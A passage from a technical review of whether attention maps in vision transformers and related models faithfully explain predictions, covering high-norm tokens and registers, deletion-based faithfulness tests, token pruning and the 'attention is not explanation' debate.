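The LOST score is the share of images in which the algorithm locates an object correctly. Adding registers raised it by 15 to 20 points for DeiT-III and DINOv2, though DINOv2 with registers remained below the original DINO's 61.9%. ImageNet accuracy, measured with a linear classifier on the final features, barely changed in any of the three models. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have very different maps.

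OpenCLIP did not benefit, probably because Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the value vectors for this model. Those vectors show no spots even without registers, whereas the queries and keys do. The value projection apparently filters out whatever makes these tokens unusual. A high-norm token in OpenCLIP may therefore receive a large attention weight but pass on little of its unusual content, much as the separator token in BERT receives large weights but has short value vectors.

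### The neurons that create high-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced high-norm tokens to a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks. In an OpenCLIP model of Base size, these tokens appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and the class token then attends strongly to them. Language-model researchers call tokens that attract excessive attention "attention sinks". Averaged over 1,000 images, fewer than ten neurons in the layer 6 block were consistently very active at the affected patches. The Large DINOv2 model showed the same sequence around layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

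To show that these "register neurons" cause the effect, Jiang and colleagues edited them while the model was running. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then acquired the long vector and the class token's attention, and the other patches lost both. Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when those neurons were given the register neurons' high activations.

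The same edit can remove the spots from a model that has already been trained. Jiang and colleagues appended one extra token, initially all zeros, and moved the activations there. With this "test-time register", DINOv2's LOST score on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. In the vision-language model LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, the edit removed bright spots from the language model's attention to the image, and the average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

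Cleaner-looking attention maps did not always match objects better. Jiang and colleagues converted the class token's averaged last-layer attention into masks and compared them with object outlines in ImageNet photographs. The mean intersection over union was 38.3 for plain DINOv2, 38.9 with a test-time register and 33.9 for the version with trained registers. The version with trained registers nevertheless labelled more pixels correctly (91.4% against 87.6%). OpenCLIP's mean intersection over union rose from 34.7 to 40.0, but its pixel accuracy fell slightly.

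It is not yet clear what the high-norm tokens do for the model. Jiang and colleagues found that a test-time register contains global information. A probe on it reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as on the original high-norm token, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image. But they also found signs of a simpler function, which is to hold large activations. Dividing the activations among up to five test-time registers hardly changed what the registers contributed to other tokens (cosine similarity of at least 0.985, where 1 means the same direction). For a model with four trained registers, one artificial token that combined their largest entries reproduced the contribution with a similarity of 0.834. These results fit earlier work that treats such tokens as a nearly constant bias added through attention. The two functions are compatible, and because 0.834 is below 1, trained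 registers may do more than hold large activations.

### Which claims hold in other models

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of Darcet and colleagues on more models, including Swin and PVT. These two are hierarchical vision transformers, which work at several resolutions, and they have no class token.

The bright spots in attention maps were high-norm tokens in the largest DINOv2 model, but this does not hold in general. In the Large version, some patches receive very high attention although their output vectors are not unusually long. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring norms at different layers. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured them after the last layer, but Jiang and colleagues report that the highest norms in the Large model drop there, so they identified the tokens one layer earlier.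 Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that the high-attention tokens in this model's last layer have long keys but short values. A map of vector lengths can therefore look clean even when the attention map does not.

High-norm tokens arise in some small vision transformers as well as large ones. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in small models including DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base, which had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP Huge. They found none in DINOv2 Base. Darcet and colleagues had already seen the spots in Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so their size threshold applies to DINOv2 and not to vision transformers as a whole.

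In the largest DINOv2, DeiT-III Medium and OpenCLIP Base, the affected patches arose where the image was redundant, meaning they were more similar to their neighbours than other patches were. In Swin they were only marginally more similar, and in PVT there was no meaningful difference.

**They contain little local and much global information.** The table gives the accuracy of probes on single tokens.

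| Model | Position: ordinary token | Position: high-norm token | Category: ordinary token | Category: high-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Giant | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin Small | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

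The claim about global information held in the three plain vision transformers with clear high-norm tokens, where the advantage was about 10 to 18 points. The evidence on local information is more mixed. High-norm tokens were worse for reconstructing pixels in all four plain models, but outside the DINOv2 family the probe could hardly determine the position of any token. PVT's 100% result may not mean much, because Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the top 2% in each model, which is about one token on PVT's final 7 by 7 grid. If that token always sat in the same place, a probe could name its position without reading anything about it from the image. The 2% rule also explains why DINOv2 Small appears in the table even though its maps show no spots.

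Registers remove the spots without loss of accuracy. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed this for DINOv2, the only model they studied that has a public version with registers. Its accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points with registers, depending on model size. Register neurons explain how high-norm tokens form during a run, but they leave open why training produces these neurons and tokens.

### Interpreting high attention on a background patch

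Two experiments by Jiang and colleagues provide evidence that when an attention map shows a bright patch of empty sky, the model is not relying on the sky and the bright patch is not noise.

In the first experiment, Jiang and colleagues placed high-norm tokens on text. CLIP is prone to typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes the model name the word instead of the object. On about 1,000 such photographs, the attack succeeded 50.5% of the time. When they moved the activations of the register neurons to the patches that contained the text, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as after painting over the text (7.6%). In their tests on OpenCLIP and DINOv2, patches that received these activations also drew the class token's attention. A patch can thus attract strong attention while its own content has almost no influence on the answer.

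In the other experiment, they set the register neurons to zero everywhere, so that no high-norm tokens could form. OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet images to category names without further training fell by about 20%. When they moved the activations to an extra token instead, the accuracy did not change. The model therefore needs a high-norm token somewhere, but that token does not have to be at a particular image patch.

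A background patch with high attention may therefore show nothing important, even if its token affects the model's output. Attention weights apply to tokens, but questions about importance are usually about pixels. If someone paints over the sky, the model may form its high-norm token on another plain patch and give the same answer. A test that removes patches could then rate the attention map as unfaithful even though the token mattered. For the same reason, an attacker who overwrites the patch with the most attention can't be sure of changing the model's answer.

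An attention map that closely matches an object's outline doesn't show that the model relies on the object either. A model that relies on the water around a boat could have the same attention map as one that relies on the hull, if enough information about the water reached the boat's tokens in earlier layers.

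## Tests that remove patches ranked by attention

Researchers test the faithfulness of a whole attention map by ranking the patches by score, removing them in order, and recording how the model's answer changes. If the map is faithful, removing the highest-scoring patches first should change the answer early and sharply, while removing the lowest-scoring ones first should change it little until most patches are gone.

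### Deletion and insertion curves

Let p(f) be the model's confidence in a category after the top-ranked fraction f of the image has gone. The area under the deletion curve is

deletion AUC = ∫₀¹ p(f) df,

and a low value counts in the map's favour. Some researchers plot accuracy over many images instead of confidence on one. In either case they measure a few points and join them with straight lines. In this invented example, the columns give the confidence after each share of the image has gone.

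| Order of removal | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Random | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

For map A, the area is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.25, with the first and last confidences halved. Most of what the model needed was in the top quarter of the map. A random order does better than map B, whose area is 0.55. An AUC therefore means little without a random baseline from the same model and images.

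The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked patches first, so a large area under the curve indicates a good ranking. A large area is also good when deletion starts with the lowest-ranked patches. A random ranking gives the same area on average whether deletion starts from the top or the bottom, so the difference between these two deletion areas indicates how well a ranking identifies the patches the model uses.

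### Attention compared with gradient and relevance methods

Chefer and colleagues ran both deletion tests on ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They compared attention with their own method, which combines gradients and relevance, and with three others: Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and a partial version of LRP that stops at the last attention layer. Grad-CAM, which comes from work on CNNs, weights a late layer's features by their gradients for the category. The areas below are percentages for the predicted category, and the last column is the difference between them.

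| Method | Top-ranked first (lower is better) | Bottom-ranked first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |

Attention contains information about what this model uses, since both attention scores give very different results when the top-ranked pixels are removed first than when they are removed last. Rollout comes within about three points of the best method when they are removed first and about one point when they are removed last. Using gradients or relevance does not guarantee a better ranking. Full LRP barely distinguishes important pixels from unimportant ones here, and Grad-CAM does worse than last-layer attention. When Chefer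 and colleagues applied their gradient and relevance weighting to the last layer alone, the top-first area was 18.01, against 23.99 for that layer's unweighted attention. Most of the improvement over last-layer attention therefore did not require combining layers.

Part of the advantage of gradient methods may come from using the category, which rollout ignores. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested this on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They made category-free versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three diagnoses, using absolute gradients. The table gives deletion AUC (lower is better).

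| Method | For one diagnosis | Category-free |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Random order | – | 0.512 |

Without category information, gradient-weighted rollout was no better than ordinary rollout. Both attention scores clearly beat the random order, but rollout had no advantage over the last layer, unlike on ImageNet. GMAR, which beat rollout in the tests of Jo and colleagues, scored slightly worse than rollout here, though the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. The test set had only 116 scans, and the model diagnosed 57% of them correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that low accuracy does not invalidate the comparison, since faithfulness concerns the model as it is, but the ranking of methods may differ in a stronger model.

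In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) defend attention and attribute many of its weaknesses to averaging. Their method, RFEM, computes a separate rollout for each head position, multiplying the first head of every layer together, then the second, and so on. In each product it keeps only the entries that are at least a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. It then adds up what remains, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum. A second version multiplies the attention by its gradients first. The filter avoids diluting a strong head with flat ones, but the way RFEM combines layers is hard to justify. The output projection mixes the heads between layers, so the first head of one layer has no special connection to the first head of the next.

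RFEM's gains over rollout were small. On photographs of Mexican buildings, deletion AUC fell from 0.345 for rollout to 0.323 with the filter and 0.282 with the filter and gradients. On 1,000 everyday scenes from the SALICON dataset, all seven methods scored between 0.312 and 0.325, so the test hardly distinguished them.

Ayyar and colleagues also compared top-first and bottom-first deletion on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using a score that is higher for better rankings. RFEM scored 8.05 without gradients and 8.33 with them, ahead of rollout but below AttnLRP, a recent form of relevance propagation for transformers, which scored 8.69. A random map scored 0.02. A map that marks the centre of every image scored 1.26, so photographers' habit of centring the object explains only a small part of the result.

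### Whether scores have the right sign and size

Deletion curves combine the effects of many patches, which can hide a few serious errors at the top of the ranking. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested only the item with the largest score. Let w be that score and ΔC the model's confidence in its answer before the item is removed minus its confidence afterwards. The map fails for an input if w and ΔC have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so attention fails whenever removing the top item makes the model more confident.

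The table gives the failure rates for attention and three modified scores on customer reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

In 40% of the image questions, the region with the most attention therefore counted against the answer. Liu and colleagues attribute attention's failures mainly to its lack of negative values, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Attention times the absolute gradient is never negative either, yet it failed in only 25% of the image questions. The improvement must come from choosing a different top item, so attention also often chose the wrong one.

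The rates do not transfer directly to vision transformers, because the text classifiers were recurrent or convolutional networks with attention added and the image models took their regions from CNNs. Liu and colleagues also found more failures as they added layers to the text classifiers, so their results give no reason to expect fewer in a deep transformer. In two of the image models, attention failed the sign test about 40% of the time but matched or beat attention times gradient on two common removal measures. A good deletion curve is therefore weak support for relying on one top-ranked patch, as an attacker who can overwrite only a single square does.

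Even a map with the right order and signs can exaggerate the differences between patches. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, tested whether large differences in score correspond to large differences in effect. They sorted the pixels into ten equal groups by score, replaced one group at a time with the image's mean value and recorded the drop in confidence. If sᵢ is the total score of group i and dᵢ the drop that its removal causes, their coefficient, SaCo, is

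F = Σ ±(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|,

summed over all pairs with sᵢ ≥ sⱼ. The sign is plus if dᵢ ≥ dⱼ and minus otherwise. Suppose that three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and that removing them lowers the confidence by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group correctly outranks both others, which contributes 3 + 5. The second group has a higher score than the third but a smaller effect, which subtracts 2. The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. A perfect order scores 1, and random scores average 0.

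Averaged over ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-Base on ImageNet, the results were as follows.

| Attention used | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers combined | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Combining the layers raised the score and including gradients raised it more, but even the best score is far from 1. Grad-CAM scored only 0.11 and LRP 0.01, which matches their weak results in the test by Chefer and colleagues. The scores vary with the number of groups. Last-layer attention scored 0.32 with five groups and 0.14 with twenty. In both cases, rollout scored higher than last-layer attention, and gradient-weighted attention scored higher than both.

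SaCo removes each group alone, so it can miss importance that groups share. If two groups show the same fur, removing either one changes the model's output little, and the coefficient penalises a map that gives both a high score. Cumulative deletion detects their joint importance once it has removed both.

### What replaces the missing patches

Removing a patch usually means painting over it, and the painted image may look unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's confidence may then fall because the image is strange, even if the missing patch contained no evidence. In a ViT-Base example from Wu and colleagues, blanking the top-ranked 30% of the pixels lowered the confidence by more than 0.9 under each of three maps, one of which was random. On the usual cumulative measures, random maps sometimes scored better than established methods.

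Poolpol and colleagues measured how the method of removing patches affects the comparison. They painted the patches black, white or the darkest value in the scan. They also used attention masking, which blocks the patches inside the attention computation and so needs no substitute pixels. These are the deletion AUCs.

| Filling | Random order | Gradient-weighted rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
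| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The values for the two gradient methods hardly change, but the random baseline ranges from 0.355 to 0.512. With black filling, nearly all the drop in confidence would have occurred whichever patches were removed first. The black and white values lay outside the test scans' brightness range, which probably explains much of this effect. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking for vision transformers because it leaves the remaining pixel values unchanged and separates the methods best. Attention masking still gives the model fewer tokens than it had in training, so it only reduces the problem.

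In one study of industrial images, the choice of filling reverses the result. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares a small vision transformer using rollout with three models using Grad-CAM, namely Swin, which is a hierarchical vision transformer, and two CNNs. The models sort maps of defects on silicon wafers into nine classes. The last column uses RISE, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the confidence high. All values are deletion AUCs.

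| Model and its own map | Zero filling | Blur filling | RISE map, zero filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

Rollout looks about twice as good as any Grad-CAM map when the removed areas are filled with zeros, but it ranks third when they are blurred. Zero is the background value in a wafer map, so filling with zeros erases a defect completely, whereas blurring can reconstruct part of a compact defect from its neighbours. This is a reason to prefer zeros for wafer maps, but it does not show which filling would suit photographs.

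AUCs are also hard to compare across models, because a model whose confidence collapses easily will have a low AUC with almost any map. The RISE column largely rules out this problem for the wafer images, since all four models have similar AUCs when RISE produces their maps. RISE, which probes the model directly, also found a ranking with less than half of rollout's AUC, which shows how much rollout missed, but it needed 4,000 runs of the model per image instead of one.

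### Faithful maps and plausible maps

The same audit includes a test on MVTec, a collection of product photographs with outlines of their defects. The vision transformer's rollout map had the worst deletion AUC of the four, at 0.770, but the best overlap with the defects, at 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps. An inspector looking for a scratch would prefer the rollout map, but it could mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the classifier relied on the scratch. The size of the difference is uncertain because the experiment used a single training run and RISE no longer gave similar results across models, but the test shows that a map can overlap more with the defects than other maps do and still have a worse deletion score on the same set of images.

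Poolpol and colleagues saw a similar divergence in breast MRI. In their example of a malignant case, every method that produced a map for a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, but the methods' results on the deletion test differed widely. A radiologist could not have told by looking at the maps which one was most faithful.

Ayyar and colleagues test plausibility separately, by comparing maps with records of where people look. On the photographs of buildings, the average correlation with human gaze was 0.41 for rollout, 0.45 for RFEM and 0.49 for its gradient version. AttnLRP, the most faithful method on ImageNet, scored 0.42. They argue that an explanation can be useful to people even if it is not strictly faithful. This is reasonable for guiding a person's eye to the relevant object, but an attacker choosing which patch to alter needs a faithful map, even if it looks implausible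 to people.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use "faithful" in another sense in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*. They require the top-ranked entries of the attention vector, and the prediction, to remain nearly the same when the image changes slightly. To achieve this, they add random noise to the image and remove it with a denoising model before the transformer processes the image. Stability is useful against attacks that move attention, but a map that always marked the centre would be stable without revealing anything about the model. In the wafer study, DenseNet121's Grad-CAM maps were among the most stable but had the worst deletion AUC with zero filling.

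### Token pruning

Engineers have tested attention as a measure of importance on a large scale because discarding tokens saves time. The time needed to compute attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Pruning removes tokens from the sequence entirely, so nothing has to be filled in where they were.

In *Not All Patches are What You Need*, Liang, Ge and colleagues (2022) rank patches by the class token's attention to them, averaged over heads, and discard the lowest-ranked at layers 4, 7 and 10 of a 12-layer DeiT-Small. The keep rate is the share of patches kept at each of these layers. At a keep rate of 0.7, the number of patches falls from 196 to about 137, then 96, then 67. At 0.5, about 25 remain for the last layers.

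Liang and colleagues first pruned a trained model, then trained new models with pruning in place. Their full method, EViT, also merges the discarded tokens into one extra token, weighting each by its attention. The values are ImageNet accuracy. Without pruning, accuracy is 79.8%.

| Keep rate | Finished model | Trained with pruning | Trained with pruning and merging (EViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 79.7% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
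| 0.8 | 79.2% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| 0.7 | 78.5% | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| 0.6 | 76.8% | 79.1% | 78.9% |
| 0.5 | 73.8% | 78.4% | 78.5% |

At a keep rate of 0.7, EViT processed 50% more images per second and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. Attention is evidently good enough for this purpose. It is harder to say whether attention identifies the important patches, for two reasons.

Training can compensate for a poor selection. At a rate of 0.5, accuracy fell by 6.0 points when pruning was applied to the finished model, but by only 1.4 points when the model was trained with pruning. Much of the larger drop therefore did not come from losing information that only the discarded tokens held. Training with pruning let the model adapt to short sequences, and it could also learn to move useful information into the tokens that would be kept. Merging the discarded tokens made almost no further difference.

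The other reason is that vision transformers tolerate the loss of many patches, an observation that helped lead Liang and colleagues to their method. If accuracy stays high whichever patches are removed, high accuracy under one selection is weak evidence that it kept the important patches. The comparisons above don't include a random or fixed selection as a baseline.

In *Which Tokens to Use?*, Haurum, Escalera and colleagues (2023) compared ten published methods with a fixed baseline that keeps the patches nearest the centre, regardless of the image's content. They inserted the methods into the same DeiT models at the same three stages and trained them all in the same way. The table gives the accuracy of DeiT-Small on ImageNet and on NABirds, a set of 555 bird categories. Without pruning, the model reaches 79.9% on ImageNet and 80.6% on NABirds.

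| Keep rate | Patch tokens left at the end | ImageNet: most attention | ImageNet: nearest centre | NABirds: most attention | NABirds: nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 143 | 79.9% | 79.3% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| 0.70 | 67 | 79.2% | 77.4% | 80.7% | 77.5% |
| 0.50 | 25 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 72.1% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 72.9% | 70.5% | 76.3% | 64.3% |

At a keep rate of 0.9, over a quarter of the patch tokens are gone by the last stage, yet the two rules differ by only about half a point. So many patches are redundant that pruning at this rate tests almost nothing about whether attention ranks them correctly. At lower rates attention does better than the other rule, and its advantage is much larger for birds than for ImageNet, where it never exceeds about three points. Telling similar species apart can depend on a small detail, and the bird may not be in the middle of the picture,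 whereas the object in an ImageNet picture usually is. The bird results are the stronger evidence that the class token's attention finds useful tokens.

The last row also shows that pruning tokens is very different from removing pixels. Three patches alone could not show enough of an object to classify 70% of ImageNet photographs. Before the other tokens are discarded, the class token and the surviving patches have taken in information from them over several layers. If discarding a token at layer 10 doesn't reduce accuracy, this shows only that the remaining layers don't need it, and its patch may still have contributed earlier. A high-norm token on plain background may be worth keeping even though its patch shows little.

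Attention is not always the best guide to which tokens to combine or discard. ToMe, which merges similar tokens, reached 78.3% on ImageNet at a keep rate of 0.5, slightly above the attention rule's 77.8%. On birds it reached only 75.0%, against 80.4% for the attention rule. ToMe exploits redundancy without estimating importance, and apparently it can average away the details that distinguish species. Over all datasets and model sizes, the simple attention rule and EViT had the two best average ranks of the methods that Haurum and colleagues compared.

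### Pruning in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes image tokens from its vision encoder to a language model, where they usually far outnumber the words. Engineers can rank the image tokens by attention inside the encoder or by the attention they receive from the text. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes several variants, including FastV, which uses the attention from the output token at one early layer of the language model, and SparseVLM, which first selects the words that relate to the image and then averages their attention.

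*E2S-Pruner* (2026) describes the conventional procedure as averaging over the heads and then over the layers to give each image token one score. Its own basic score for a head is the mean match between the text queries and the image token's key. It omits the softmax, so the scores do not have to sum to a fixed total.

The best attention scores for ranking patches depend on the depth at which pruning happens. Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LearnPruner*, found that attention sinks in vision encoders draw attention away from the informative foreground, and that text-to-image attention in the middle layers of the language model was a better guide. Other researchers had found that attention in language models depends on a token's position, but text-to-image attention proved resistant to this bias. Takezoe and colleagues therefore used a small trained module instead of encoder attention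 for the first round of pruning, and text-to-image attention for the second. *When Text Matters* (2026) also uses text-to-image attention midway through the language model, but keeps encoder attention for the early round. It reports that performance held up well in three models on eight benchmarks.

In deep layers, removing patches ranked by attention may work no better than removing them at random. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) compares published pruning methods with random pruning at different layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available vision-language model. No method beat random pruning from layer 21 onwards on MME, a broad test of image understanding, or from layer 24 onwards on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs. The paper's interpretation of the later layer on TextVQA is that the model uses image tokens in deeper layers when a task depends heavily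 on visual detail.

Pruning by attention may perform no better than random pruning because the remaining image tokens all contain much the same information, so any sample of them works about equally well. Alternatively, the language model may have already moved the relevant information into the text tokens, so the image tokens no longer affect the answer. Removing every image token from layer 21 onwards would help distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should hold up only under the second.

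## Experiments that replace or reweight attention

Removing a patch changes the model's input as well as its attention. To study attention by itself, researchers keep the image fixed and change the attention weights, or train one model to use another model's attention weights. The results depend partly on how softmax redistributes attention.

### How a change in attention changes the features

Consider one token in one head. Let zⱼ be its logit for token j, the number that enters softmax, and let Z be the sum of e raised to each logit. The attention weight on token j is then aⱼ = e^(zⱼ)/Z. Now suppose that only the logits of a region H change, so that Z becomes Z′. For a token outside H, the numerator stays the same and the weight becomes aⱼ × Z/Z′. Let m be the attention mass on H before the change and m′ the mass after it. The weights outside H add up to 1 − m before and 1 − m′ after, so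 Z/Z′ must equal (1 − m′)/(1 − m). Therefore

a′ⱼ = aⱼ × (1 − m′)/(1 − m) for every token j outside H.

All the other tokens gain or lose by the same factor, whatever they depict.

For example, suppose three patches have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first patch's logit falls by ln 6, about 1.79. This divides the first weight by 6, leaving 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which softmax rescales to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 so that they sum to 1. The formula gives the same doubling of the other two weights, since (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.6) = 2.

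If every logit in H rises by the same amount δ, the odds of attending to H are multiplied by e^δ:

m′/(1 − m′) = e^δ × m/(1 − m).

The same change in logits moves much more attention when a region already has about half of it than when it has almost none. Adding ln 6 to a region's logits raises its share of attention from 0.50 to 0.86, but only from 0.01 to 0.06.

The effect on the head's output also depends on the value vectors. When all logits in H shift equally, the output changes by

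(m′ − m) × (v_H − v_R),

where v_H is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors in H and v_R is the average over the rest. If the three patches have values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the output moves from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.6). If all three values were equal, the output would not move at all, although a heat map of the weights would look completely different. Neighbouring patches of the same lawn may come close to this case.

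The layer adds the head's projected output to the token, which carries the change into the next layer. There, the altered token has a new query, so it attends to different tokens. Its key and value are also new, so other tokens attend to it differently and receive different content from it. Editing a single row of one attention matrix can therefore affect every token one layer later.

In the same example, suppose the token was (1, 1) before it received the head's output. Adding that output gives (1.6, 1.3) without the edit and (1.2, 1.6) with it. Suppose the next layer uses this vector as a query against two patches whose keys are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Ignoring normalisation and the division by √d, the logits are 3.2 and 2.6 without the edit, and 2.4 and 3.2 with it. The first patch's weight falls from 0.65 to 0.31, even though the edit was made in an earlier layer. In a real model, the normalisation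 layers rescale each token, so the same change has less effect on a long vector than on a short one.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known experiments with substituted weights come from language models with only one attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. The attention layer averages these vectors with learned weights, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that weights that faithfully explain the prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

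They first compared attention with input gradients and with the effect of removing each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For comparison, they tested a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Ranges in the table cover the two classes.

| Task | Recurrent: gradients | Recurrent: word removal | Separate words: gradients |
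|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Attention agreed only weakly with gradients or word removal in the recurrent models, but much better when each vector stood for a single word. Jain and Wallace suspected that this was because the recurrent encoder mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector. They acknowledged that many irrelevant words could artificially lower the rank correlation, τ. But those words should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and word removal, which was usually considerably higher.

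"Attention is not Explanation" next kept the word vectors fixed and replaced the attention weights. Shuffling the weights 100 times per text often changed the prediction very little, even when one word had received most of the attention. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap. For many texts the search came close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the model's original attention was concentrated on "waste" and the substitute attention on "was", yet both gave the same score of 0.01.

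The diabetes task was an exception. When the model had detected signs of diabetes, changing its attention usually changed the answer, probably because a few words in the record carry nearly all the evidence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitutions. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with the rest of the network, so weights chosen separately for each text may be ones that no trained model would produce. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. A film review has 179 tokens on average, and the classifier reduces them to a single score, so many sets of weights should be expected to give the same score. The weights must satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the score, which leaves 177 independent directions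 in which they can change without affecting the score.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests for whether attention is informative in a given model. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights for all words. If accuracy stays the same, the task does not need attention and provides little evidence about whether attention explains predictions. Another trains the model eight times from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies between runs. On the diabetes task, the weights for negative cases varied so much that the large differences Jain and Wallace had found there seem less impressive.

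The other two tests work together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial model to imitate the original model's predictions while attending differently. Its loss for each text is

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where ŷ stands for the predictions and α for the attention weights of the adversary a and the original b. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences in predicted probability, KL is a measure of how far the weights diverge, and λ sets how strongly training rewards divergence. They then gave each model's weights to a simple network that processes every word separately and tested whether the weights helped it. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

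| Classifier and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Separate words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words, recurrent model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
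| Separate words, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with its own learned weights, so the recurrent model's weights pick out informative words. On both sentiment tasks, it performed worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original attention had learned something about the words that an adversary cannot easily replace.

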